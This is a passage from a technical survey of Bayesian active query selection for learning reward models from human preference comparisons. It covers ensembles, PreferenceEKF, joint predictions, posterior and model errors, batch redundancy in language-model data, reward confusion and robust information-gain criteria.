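If every member is certain of its own prediction, the subtracted term is zero and EIG becomes $h(f)$, which ranks queries in the same order as $f(1-f)$. Counting votes is therefore reasonable when the person answering never errs. Overconfident members also remove most of the advantage of EIG, because near ties can no longer be identified from their predictions.

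A third version measures the uncertainty of each response's reward separately. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) computes the mean and standard deviation of each reward across the heads. One of its selection rules selects the pair with the widest gap between the highest and lowest plausible probabilities of preference. This rule can count an offset between heads as uncertainty, even though the offset doesn't affect the predicted preference and no number of comparisons can correct it. Suppose one head gives two responses rewards of 0 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 6. Both heads predict a 73% chance that the person prefers the second response, so the EIG is zero. But each reward has a standard deviation of 2.5, and bounds one standard deviation either side of each mean put the probability anywhere from 2% to 99.8%.

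### Ensembles and dropout in offline learning

Shin and colleagues ran an early comparison of these choices in offline learning, where a robot learns only from recorded behaviour. Their program picked pairs of recorded segments, asked which was better, learned a reward from the answers and trained a policy on the same recordings. They compared two ways to approximate the posterior, an ensemble of seven networks and 30 dropout samples, and two ways to choose queries, vote disagreement and information gain. Different random starting weights were enough to make the seven networks diverse. The simulated person always chose the segment with the higher true return.

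They first checked whether the standard data sets could test a reward model. In many of them, a reward of zero everywhere produced policies about as good as the true reward did, because the policy learner mostly imitated the recordings. They therefore focused on five tasks where a trivial reward did clearly worse. The table shows their average results over those tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. It also shows accuracy on held-out comparisons after ten rounds of questions, averaged over six tasks.

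| Questions chosen by | Policy score | Accuracy on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, disagreement | 97.5 | 91.2% |
| Ensemble, information gain | 102.3 | 90.7% |
| Dropout, disagreement | 71.9 | 90.9% |
| Dropout, information gain | 69.4 | 87.7% |
| Random | 87.1 | 86.1% |

Shin and colleagues recommended ensemble disagreement, which had the best policy score on three of the five tasks. Information gain had a higher average across tasks only because of a kitchen task, on which it scored 159 and disagreement scored 105. Each of these scores is a mean of three runs. With an average less sensitive to outliers, disagreement led on that task by 139 to 103.

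The policy scores also depended on the policy learner. With a different learner, ensemble disagreement scored 55 and 33 on the two maze tasks, while ensemble information gain scored 100 and 115. Dropout with disagreement did as well as either ensemble method on held-out comparison accuracy, which measures the reward model more directly. In a small study, six people each answered 100 random questions, and the selection methods then chose from those questions. With the answers pooled, ensemble disagreement scored 122.6 and random selection 122.5.

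### PreferenceEKF: filtering in 200 dimensions

Zhou and Biyik avoid training several networks. Their method, PreferenceEKF, keeps one Gaussian over 200 numbers, $z$, and maps each value of $z$ to a complete set of network weights:

$$\theta(z) = \theta_* + Uz.$$

To build the map, the program trains a network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 gradient steps. It discards the weights from the first 20 steps and keeps those from every second step after that, which leaves 200 sets. The main directions of variation among these sets form the columns of $U$, and the last set is $\theta_*$.

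An extended Kalman filter then updates the Gaussian after each answer. A Kalman filter tracks an unknown state from noisy measurements. The extended version replaces a curved measurement function with its tangent at the current mean. Here the state is $z$, and the measurement is the answer $y$, which is 1 for $A$ and 0 for $B$. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of $A$ at the mean $\mu$, and $g$ its gradient with respect to $z$. Written for a single probability, the update is

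$$k = \frac{\Sigma g}{g^\top\Sigma g + v}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + k\,(y - p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - k\,g^\top\Sigma.$$

Every answer narrows the Gaussian along $g$, and a more surprising answer moves the mean further. The program repeats the tangent approximation five times per answer and adds a little variance between answers. To score queries, it draws 100 values of $z$, maps them to networks and applies the single-loop formula.

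If the noise variance $v$ were $p(1-p)$, the covariance update would match the one for a linear reward under the Laplace approximation. Zhou and Biyik fix $v$ at 0.07 instead. When both options are equally likely to be chosen, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, so the filter gives that answer more weight than the Bradley-Terry model justifies. They found the method sensitive to $v$ and the other two noise settings. With too much prior variance and too little measurement noise, the network overfitted after a few questions.

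The experiments compared PreferenceEKF with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation over the whole network, and MCMC over the last layer. They used 12 data sets of simulated walking, maze navigation and pen twirling with a robot hand. The learner asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs, and simulated people chose the worse segment roughly 5–15% of the time. Each method ran with 12 random seeds per task, once with questions chosen by information gain and once with random questions. The score is the normalised area under the curve of log-likelihood on held-out answers, so faster learning gives a higher score.

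| Method | Gain from choosing questions | $p$-value | Lead of PreferenceEKF, both choosing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | < 0.001 | 0.01 |

PreferenceEKF scored significantly higher than the ensemble, dropout and Laplace, but its lead over last-layer MCMC was not significant ($p = 0.064$). Choosing its questions instead of asking random ones barely improved its score. Judging by the figures, PreferenceEKF with random questions scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen ones. Most of its advantage therefore comes from fitting a reward model well to few answers, not from asking better questions. It stayed ahead when every method used only five samples.

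PreferenceEKF was also much faster. A run took 12 minutes, about a fifth of the ensemble's time, while Laplace took 355 minutes and last-layer MCMC took 780. The filter used each answer once, whereas the other methods retrained on all past answers after every question. When Zhou and Biyik cut the other methods' gradient steps to match the filter's computation, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace no longer fitted the preferences, but last-layer MCMC still did.

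Information gain was the only selection rule that matched or beat random selection for all five methods. Neither PreferenceEKF nor last-layer MCMC improved on random questions when using disagreement or the entropy of the predicted answer. Shin and colleagues had favoured disagreement, and differences between the simulated people may partly explain why. Shin and colleagues' simulated people never made mistakes, so votes and information gain should agree. Zhou and Biyik's did make mistakes, which made recognising near ties more useful.

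Policies trained on the five methods' reward models performed about equally well, even though some of the models fitted the preferences better than others. These policies did as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. On three tasks with recordings from real robot arms, where the person preferred a successful attempt to a failed one, PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC again fitted the preferences best.

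With crowd-sourced human answers, no method fitted well, and choosing the questions improved none of them. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to annotators having different preferences. They describe their method as suited to a single annotator because its Gaussian has one peak, and suggest particle filters for posteriors with several peaks. But each particle would still be one reward function for everybody, so the model of the answers would also have to allow for several kinds of people.

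They have not tested the method on reward models the size of a large language model. For a reward model that reads images, they filtered only the scoring head, in 500 dimensions, and started from 150 labelled comparisons instead of eight. Choosing questions helped on average across three tasks, but the benefit varied by task.

### How many members are enough

Ensembles usually have ten members or fewer because of the computation they need, as Osband and colleagues note in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. Even if the members were independent samples from the true posterior, an ensemble of five would have a 77% chance of including none of the reward functions in a group with 5% of the posterior probability. With 100 members the chance falls to 0.6%. Small ensembles also underestimate EIG on average because the single-loop estimator is biased downward.

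Shin and colleagues tested ensembles of 3, 7 and 14 networks on one hopping-robot task. Selecting queries by disagreement gave returns of 1,025, 1,116 and 1,100, and selecting them by information gain gave 1,089, 1,092 and 1,129. They concluded that information gain may need fewer networks. However, a constant reward gave a higher return, 1,193, on the same data, so returns on this task can hardly be used to tell a good reward model from a bad one.

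Zhou and Biyik's test is more informative, although it used only three seeds. The table shows the final log-likelihood per held-out answer, where higher is better.

| Samples | PreferenceEKF | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.52 | −0.77 |
| 30 | −0.27 | −0.46 | −0.70 |
| 100 | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.72 |
| 150 | −0.22 | −0.37 | −0.63 |

The ensemble changed little up to 75 members but was clearly better with 100, as the typical probability it gave to the correct answer rose from about 60% to 73%. Five samples were enough for PreferenceEKF, and extra samples did not fix dropout's poor performance. Extra ensemble members improve both the averaged prediction and the choice of questions, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Researchers have used from 10 to 100 heads on a language model, but in different systems, so these figures do not show what the extra heads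 contribute.

### Judging one answer or several together

A marginal prediction gives the probability of one answer, while a joint prediction gives the probability of several answers at once. Suppose two learners both give $A$ a 50% chance. One of them is sure that the options are equally good. The other is sure that the person has a firm preference but does not know which. If the person answers the same question twice, with fresh noise each time, the first learner expects $A$ both times with probability 25% and the second with probability 50%. In general,

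$$P(A \text{ twice}) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta^2] = \bar p^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p_\theta),$$

where $\bar p$ is the marginal answer probability. The variance on the right largely determines the EIG, and the marginal prediction contains no trace of it. A test on single answers can therefore give both learners the same score, although the question is worth 0 bits to one and 1 bit to the other.

*The Neural Testbed* measured both kinds of prediction, using the KL divergence from the true probabilities:

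| Method | Error on one answer | Error on ten answers together |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| MCMC with noisy gradients | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods perform almost equally well when predicting single answers. When predicting ten answers jointly, the plain ensemble and dropout barely improve on one network, while prior functions cut the ensemble's error by a quarter. Osband and colleagues also tested the methods on repeated decisions with uncertain rewards. Methods with lower joint error made better decisions, while marginal error, the error on single answers, had no significant correlation with success. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) found the same contrast between marginal and joint predictions on real data sets. *Promises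 and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) found that the Laplace approximation did unexpectedly badly on the same benchmark, but did not explain why.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* supports this pattern with a proof that a model with a small marginal error can lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a small enough joint error guarantees nearly optimal decisions. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Good joint predictions don't require a large ensemble. On the ImageNet image collection, a small add-on network called an epinet, which takes a random Gaussian vector as its index, made better joint predictions than 100 separate networks, with fewer parameters than two of them.

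There is less direct evidence on preferences. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained a single head and a set of ten heads on 40,000 comparisons each. The two predicted single answers about equally well, but the ten heads had a much lower joint error. The researchers measured joint error with a test built around pairs of inputs, because answers about unrelated inputs reveal little about how predictions depend on each other. They call the result a sanity check, since a single head represents no uncertainty about the reward and is therefore a weak baseline.

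Zhou and Biyik scored predictions of single answers and left joint predictions to future work. Their ranking shows which methods predict well after few answers, but the quality of each method's uncertainty appears only indirectly, in how much the method gains from choosing questions instead of asking random ones. The plain ensemble gained the most, although it had barely beaten a single network in *The Neural Testbed*. It may simply have had more room to improve, since it learned much less than PreferenceEKF from random questions.

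## How errors in the posterior change which queries are chosen

A learner asks the query with the highest estimated EIG, so an error in the reward posterior does harm only when it ranks the wrong query first. Getting every variance wrong by the same factor usually has little effect on the choice. Ignoring a correlation between two reward weights, or missing one of two peaks in the posterior, can make the learner skip its most useful query, and it may never discover the mistake from the answers it collects instead. A wrong model of how people answer is a separate problem that even an exact posterior would not fix.

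### Errors that preserve the ranking

Adding the same constant to every EIG estimate, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, doesn't change which query ranks highest. Errors matter to the extent that they make the learner choose a query that provides less information than the best one.

Suppose a Gaussian approximation has the correct mean, but its covariance is the correct covariance multiplied by a factor $c > 1$. For small variances, the EIG is about $\tfrac12 p(1-p)v$, where $v$ is the variance of the reward difference. Every query's score is therefore too large by a factor of about $c$, and the ranking hardly changes.

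The argument weakens as the variances grow. Suppose one query has evenly matched options and $v = 0.1$, and another has a mean reward difference of 2 and $v = 0.2$. Their EIGs are 0.017 and 0.015 bits. Doubling both variances roughly doubles both EIGs and keeps their order. Multiplying the original variances by ten gives 0.135 and 0.148 bits, which reverses the order. Even then, if the original variances are correct, the learner loses only 0.002 bits by asking the second query.

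The overall scale does matter when a program compares the EIG with another quantity. For example, the stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues subtracts the cost of a question from its EIG, so an inflated covariance makes the robot ask too many questions.

Errors do more harm when they affect some queries more than others. Go and Isaac (2022) note in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* that the ranking of experiments by EIG is sensitive to the prior, and that estimating EIG from samples causes errors much like those from slightly altering the prior.

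### A dropped correlation

Suppose the coffee robot is learning two weights, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. This correlation arises when most past questions traded one feature against the other, because the answers reveal the difference between the weights but little about their sum.

For a query with feature difference $(1, 1)$, the variance of the reward difference is $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.9 = 3.8$. For $(1, -1)$ it is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2$, so the robot should ask the first query.

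Many programs save memory with a factorised Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent. Standard variational inference fits it by minimising the KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior. For a Gaussian posterior, the best fit gives each weight the variance it would have if the other weight were known. Here that variance is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so both queries get a variance of 0.38.

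| Feature difference | True variance | True EIG (bits) | Factorised variance | Factorised EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 3.80 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| $(1.1, -1.1)$ | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.07 |

The factorised Gaussian gives the first two queries the same estimated information gain. If the pool also contains the third query, whose options differ by 10% more than those of the second, the robot asks the third and loses 88% of the available information.

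The factorised Gaussian ties the first two queries because it ignores correlations between the weights, not because its variances are too small. Even with the correct variance of 1 for each weight, it would give both queries a variance of 2. A full covariance matrix with every entry ten times too small would still rank them correctly.

### A missing peak

Suppose the posterior has two narrow peaks of equal weight, and the reward difference on some query is +2 for reward functions near one peak and −2 for those near the other. The probability of choosing $A$ is then 0.88 near the first peak and 0.12 near the second. The answer has an entropy of 1 bit under the posterior and 0.53 bits given the parameters, so the EIG is 0.47 bits.

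A Gaussian fitted around the first peak represents only the prediction of +2. If its standard deviation for the reward difference is 0.3, it gives the query an EIG of 0.007 bits. A second query, whose options are evenly matched under both peaks, gets 0.016 bits with the same standard deviation. The robot therefore asks the second query, although the first is about 30 times as informative. It will not ask the first query, which would expose its mistake, as long as other queries score more than 0.007 bits.

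A Gaussian wide enough to cover both peaks also fits the posterior badly, since it puts most of its probability between them, where the true posterior has almost none. But with mean 0 and variance 4.09, it gives the first query an estimated information gain of 0.34 bits, so that query ranks first. An approximation that is too broad can therefore be safer for choosing queries than one that fits a single peak closely.

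### The feedback loop

If a learner asks random questions, some answers will contradict a poor posterior and help to correct it. An active learner instead uses the posterior to choose the data that will update it, so whatever the posterior misses will also be missing from the data. Small data sets make this worse. *Knowing what to know* (2023) describes the same risk for experiments that start from a misinformed prior, where choosing data on the basis of the resulting inferences can worsen the prior's effect.

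Rainforth and colleagues report that adaptive experiments occasionally get stuck on similar queries, because the posterior represents uncertainty within the model but not about the model itself. Their extreme example is linear regression, where the EIG about the coefficients is always highest at the ends of the input range.

Suppose the true curve is $y = x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and the learner fits a straight line. If it measures only at −1 and 1, where $y = 1$, it fits the flat line $y = 1$, which has a mean squared error of 0.53 over the whole range. Random measurements would lead to the best straight line, $y = 1/3$, which has an error of 0.09. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, simulated fitting a linear model to a quadratic truth and found that adaptive designs generalised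 worse than random sampling.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error of a fitted function $\hat f$ into three parts. With $f^*$ for the truth and $\bar f$ for the best function the model allows,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big].$$

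The averages are over the cases in which people will use the function. For the straight line, the three parts are 0.09, 0.44 and 0, so most of the error comes from where the learner measured. In nonlinear models, the last part is positive when the fitting error adds to the model's own error and negative when it offsets that error.

Tang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the total error that grows with the largest ratio of a query's frequency in use to its frequency in training. This is a reason to mix in random queries. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training queries is drawn at random from the distribution of real use, the ratio cannot exceed $1/\varepsilon$, so one random query in five keeps it at 5 or below. The theorem assumes that training examples are independent, and chosen queries are not, so this is only a rough guide.

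### When the model of the answers is wrong

The factorised Gaussian and the missing peak are approximation errors, and better computation would remove them. A misspecified model, one that cannot match the real process under any parameters, gives a misleading posterior even if the computation is exact.

A misspecified noise level is a common example. Suppose the robot's model gives two hypotheses equal probability and assumes that the person picks the better trajectory 95% of the time, when the true rate is 73%, as if the reward gap were 1 instead of 3. After three answers to the same question, the posterior gives one hypothesis at least 95% probability, but that hypothesis is wrong 18% of the time. Drawing more samples would approximate this overconfident posterior more precisely without correcting it.

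The EIG is wrong too. The robot calculates that one answer is worth 0.71 bits. With the correct noise level it would be worth 0.16. To see what the robot really gains, take the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true hypothesis, and average the change over the person's real answers:

$$0.73\,\log_2\frac{0.95}{0.5} + 0.27\,\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.5} = -0.22 \text{ bits}.$$

On average, the answer leaves the robot worse informed than before. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) defines a similar quantity, the expected generalized information gain, which measures the information gained or lost relative to a true model. It also proposes a criterion that favours experiments likely to detect a failing model. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, 2026) shows that the experiments ranked most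 informative can produce confident but incorrect conclusions when the model or the inference is wrong. The generalized gain is difficult to use because the true model is unknown and the designer has to supply candidates for it.

Differences between annotators cause another kind of misspecification. If half of them strongly prefer $A$ and half strongly prefer $B$, a model with a single shared reward function assigns the two options about equal reward. A better sampler would not reveal the two groups, because none of the model's hypotheses includes them.

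A robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) compared several such mistakes in simulation. Some tended to make the robot overconfident and others underconfident. The median loss of reward was zero for every kind of mistake, because the robot's best behaviour often stayed the same. For one kind, however, a few very large losses dominated the average. A few successful trials are therefore weak evidence that a wrong answer model is harmless.

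### Redundant questions in language model data

Scoring queries one by one also assumes that the model will be updated before the next query, but developers of language models usually send annotators many comparisons at once. Gleave and Irving (2022) selected queries by EIG, estimated with an ensemble of fully fine-tuned models, and found no advantage over random selection. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) attribute this result to the ensemble's poor approximation of the posterior and to the assumption that the model is updated after every comparison.

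In the main data set, which consists of Reddit posts with pairs of candidate summaries, the pool has up to 92,858 comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct posts. If the ensemble is uncertain about one pair of summaries, it is likely to be uncertain about other pairs for the same post. These pairs then all score highly and enter the same batch, although an answer to one would make the others less informative. With plain EIG, only about 70% of the posts in a batch were distinct.

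Their method, BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety. The base language model turns each prompt $x$, here a post, into a vector with $d$ dimensions. The program then picks the comparison with the highest value of

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\left[\log D(x) - \frac{\psi(n(x) + 1)}{d}\right],$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses and $\beta$ sets the weight on variety. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among all prompts, so it is large for unusual prompts. The count $n(x)$ is the number of already selected prompts within that neighbour's distance, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The first selected neighbour lowers the bracket by $1/d$, the second by $1/(2d)$, and so on.

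The bracket comes from an estimate of the entropy of the selected prompts. The estimate uses distances among all the prompts in the pool, which the program needs to compute only once. A simpler estimator would use distances among the selected prompts alone, but at first these are too few to show which regions of the pool are crowded. While filling a batch, the program keeps the EIG estimates fixed and updates only the counts, which takes far less computation than computing *BatchBALD*'s joint probabilities.

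Melo and colleagues used an ensemble of small networks on a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model, and real human choices that other researchers had collected. They trained the ensemble on the Reddit comparisons and tested it on 50,719 others, as well as on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, a type of text not in the training data.

| Result | Plain EIG | BAL-PM |
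|---|---|---|
| Distinct prompts in a batch | About 70% | Nearly 100% for most of training |
| Labels saved on Reddit, compared with random selection | None | 33% |
| Labels saved on news, compared with random selection | Some | 68% |

BAL-PM also beat three methods that reduce redundancy by adding randomness to the EIG ranking. With base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM still saved 31–33% of the labels on Reddit and plain EIG saved none, so using a larger language model did not remove the redundancy.

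Removing either the EIG or the entropy term made the results worse. The entropy term depends only on the prompts, so errors in the reward posterior cannot affect it, and the learner keeps querying prompts that an inaccurate ensemble would lead it to skip. The experiments do not show how much of the benefit comes from querying these prompts and how much from avoiding near-duplicates within a batch.

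The term gives nonsensical prompts high scores if they lie far apart in the vector space, so annotators waste time on them. Melo and colleagues measured how well the reward models predicted human choices, but left training a language model with those reward models to future work.

### Reward confusion

A reward model can fit all the answers it was trained on and still depend on the wrong feature. To study this, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. In most successful recordings the agent stops at the goal, so still water predicts success, and a reward model can learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. In the other three tasks, the goal's usual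 position or colour is misleading in the same way.

Chen and colleagues compared random pairs, pairs chosen by information gain, and their own method, IMPEC, using the same number of questions for each. The learner used a neural network with a Gaussian distribution over its weights and estimated information gain from ten samples. The table gives the average true return of the trained agents over five runs.

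| Task | Random pairs | Pairs chosen by information gain | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Lava, with a misleading goal position | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Choosing pairs by information gain was not significantly better than random on any task ($p$-values from 0.26 to 0.82). One possible explanation is that the samples missed a peak of the posterior. If all ten samples reward still water, they predict the same answer to a question about a recording in which the agent stops halfway, so the question's estimated EIG is close to zero even though its answer would separate the two goals. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the samples missed a peak. Such recordings were also scarce, because low-return behaviour made up at most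 10% of the data.

IMPEC keeps a sorted list of recordings. It picks the new recording whose position in the list would be most informative, uses a few comparisons to find that position, and then infers how the recording compares with everything else in the list. A recording placed tenth of 30 yields 29 labels from far fewer questions. The method is sensitive to noise because one wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place and produce many wrong labels, though the simulated answers had little noise.

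The evidence that IMPEC outperforms random pairs is suggestive, with $p = 0.01$ on one task and $p$ between 0.08 and 0.10 on three others. In another test with 25 runs per method, the agent failed in 2 runs with IMPEC, 4 with the sorted list alone, 6 with information gain alone, and 6 with random pairs. Random pairs needed about ten times as many comparisons to produce results as consistent as IMPEC's.

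### Criteria that allow for a wrong model

Several researchers have changed the EIG to favour queries that stay informative when the model is somewhat wrong. Go and Isaac's robust EIG scores each experiment by an approximation to its lowest EIG over all priors within a fixed KL divergence of the original prior.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, let both the prior and the answer model vary. They describe a game in which the experimenter chooses a design and an opponent then chooses the least favourable process within a limited KL divergence of the model. The solution is a quantity called Sibson's mutual information, with a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that expresses trust in the model. Near $\alpha = 1$ it is approximately

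$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) - \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left[\log\frac{p(\theta \mid y, q)}{p(\theta)}\right],$$

so it penalises queries whose information gain varies greatly from case to case. For the comparison worth 0.71 bits, the variance is 0.41 in squared nats, and $\alpha = 0.9$ reduces the score by only 0.03 bits.

The same game changes how the learner should update. It raises the probability of each answer to the power $\alpha$ before multiplying it into the posterior, which makes each answer count for less. In the example of the noisy person, this turns a loss of information into a gain:

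| Power | Robot's confidence after one answer | Average real gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | −0.22 |
| 0.6 | 85% | 0.08 |
| 0.34 | 73% | 0.16 |

A power of 0.34 gives exactly the right update here, but finding it requires knowing how noisy the person's answers are, and a designer who knew that could correct the noise level instead.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method with wrong noise models on linear regression and on an A/B test, in which the experimenter decides how many subjects see each of two versions. The table shows the error in the estimated parameters over 10,000 simulated experiments.

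| $\alpha$ | Regression, random design | Regression, best design | A/B test, random design | A/B test, best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard EIG) | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.237 | 0.522 | 0.253 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

In the regression, choosing a good design mattered far more than the value of $\alpha$. In the A/B test, a random design with the cautious update beat the design selected using standard EIG, so part of the improvement did not come from the choice of design. The lowest $\alpha$ was also slightly too cautious there.

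Noise in the estimates can also lead the search to worse designs. In a regression with ten parameters, optimising the noisy estimate directly gave designs that fell short of the best possible score by 0.33 on average, and using 16 times as many outer samples reduced this shortfall only to 0.28. When designs were instead chosen at random, with better-scoring ones more likely, the same increase in samples reduced the shortfall from 0.08 to 0.02.

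Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) ran the most relevant test for preferences in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*. They replaced the answer's log probability with a loss function, both when choosing a query and when updating. In one of their four tasks, a simulated agent answered ten questions, each a choice between two baskets of goods. With a power of 0.6, the error was low whether the model was right, the data contained outliers, or the noise model was wrong.

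The power must be chosen carefully. In a drug-dosing task with a wrong model and a power of 0.2, the error grew as more data came in. Barlas and colleagues note that few methods exist for choosing the power before any data are available. They also tested the acquisition function of Tang and colleagues, which rewards representative and error-offsetting queries as well as informative ones. It had done better than purely informative selection in Tang and colleagues' experiments, but when the model was wrong in the drug-dosing task, it had much larger errors than the other methods.

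A different remedy is to make the model more flexible. Abdulsamad and colleagues cite Forster, Ivanova and Rainforth's *Improving Robustness to Model Misspecification in Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025), a workshop poster, as an example of adding expressive components such as Gaussian processes. The coffee robot could add a Gaussian process to its linear reward, which would let it learn that the person prefers a medium height. Unlike a lower power, this lets the robot represent a preference that its linear reward could not, but it also adds unknowns for the questions to resolve.

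### Four practical checks

No single test covers all these errors, but four simple ones complement each other.

| Check | Detects | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on held-out answers | A wrong noise level and overconfident predictions | Errors in how answers depend on each other |
| A long MCMC run on a small problem | Dropped correlations, missing peaks and other approximation errors | A wrong answer model, which both methods share |
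| A share of random queries | Gaps that the chosen queries avoid | Rare conflicts |
| A learner that asks only random queries | Whether choosing the queries helps at all | The reason if it does not |

One way to check calibration is to group held-out comparisons by predicted probability and measure how often the person chose the predicted option in each group. The comparisons should be random, because queries chosen for information gain come only from the parts of the pool that the posterior already marks as uncertain. With 50 answers in the 70% group, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so small errors take more answers to detect than large ones. Asking some questions twice also helps, because if people reverse their choices more often than the model predicts, the assumed noise is too low.

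The MCMC comparison used to test a Gaussian approximation can also test other approximate posteriors, on a problem with a few features and with chains started from distant points. In the correlation example, it would show a loss of 0.28 bits out of 0.32.

Random queries can reveal a missing peak because they do not depend on the posterior. If the true reward lies at the neglected peak in the earlier example, the answer to the neglected question contradicts the robot's prediction 88% of the time. But if 10% of queries are random and only one pair in 20 separates the peaks, the robot asks about such a pair at random once in 200 questions on average. A larger share of random queries finds the problem sooner but leaves fewer questions for the robot to choose.

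The random baseline should use the same reward model, the same number of answers and several random seeds, so that only the choice of questions differs. If it does as well as the active learner, the other three checks can help explain why. If they don't, redundancy within batches is worth examining, since counting the distinct prompts takes almost no work.

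## Searching for the best query in pools, continuous spaces and batches

Estimating a query's EIG is one step in the search for the best query. With 1,000 options, a learner can form 499,500 pairs, and the coffee robot's bank of 50,000 trajectories gives about 1.25 billion. Programs therefore score only part of the pool, or build a good pair directly with gradients or a formula. Noise in the scores makes the top-scoring query look more informative than it is, and the highest-scoring queries tend to provide overlapping information when they are combined in a batch.

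### Narrowing the pool

With 1,000 posterior samples, scoring all pairs of 1,000 options takes about 500 million evaluations of an answer's probability. That is feasible between questions if the program has stored each option's reward under each sample. Scoring all pairs in the robot's full bank would take 1.25 trillion evaluations before every question.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to score a random subset of the pool. A subset of $N$ pairs contains none of the best 0.1% with probability $0.999^N$, so about 4,600 pairs are enough for a 99% chance of including at least one, however large the pool is. Random subsets work badly when a few pairs are far more informative than the rest. If only one pair in 100,000 separates two peaks of the posterior, a subset of 4,600 has less than a 5% chance of containing such a pair.

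A program can also compute a rough score for every pair, such as the Gaussian formula $\tfrac12\log(1+p(1-p)v)$, and run the single-loop estimator only on the pairs that score well. The rough score can rank a good query too low, so this filter should keep far more pairs than the learner will ask about.

The same search works when the goal is to learn something other than the reward weights. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes. The system searches a pool of these comparisons for the one expected to reveal the most about a treatment's effect on a given kind of patient.

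### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 queries that are all worth 0.30 bits, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02 bits. The largest of 10,000 such errors is on average 3.85 standard deviations above zero, so the top score will be about 0.38 bits. The program selects the query with that score only because of its estimation error. The overestimate grows slowly with pool size, from 0.05 bits for 100 queries to 0.10 bits for a million.

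Here the choice of query does no harm, because every query is equally good. But if a question is worth asking only when it gains more than 0.35 bits, the robot will ask when it should stop.

The choice suffers when the queries differ. Let the true EIGs also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 bits. The query with the top score is then worth 0.054 bits more than the average query, while the best one in the pool is worth 0.077 more. Re-scoring a shortlist recovers most of the difference:

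| Procedure | Computation | Value of the chosen query above the average (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the top score | 1 | 0.054 |
| Use 50% more samples for every query | 1.5 | 0.060 |
| Re-score the top 50 with 100 times as many samples | 1.5 | 0.074 |
| Know every EIG exactly | | 0.077 |

The second round needs fresh posterior samples. Otherwise the errors that put a query on the shortlist would still be part of its new score.

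Queries with noisier estimates are also selected too often. If 100 queries have a true expected information gain of 0.50 bits and estimation errors of 0.005 bits, while 10,000 have a true gain of 0.45 bits and errors of 0.02 bits, one of the less informative queries will nearly always have the highest estimate.

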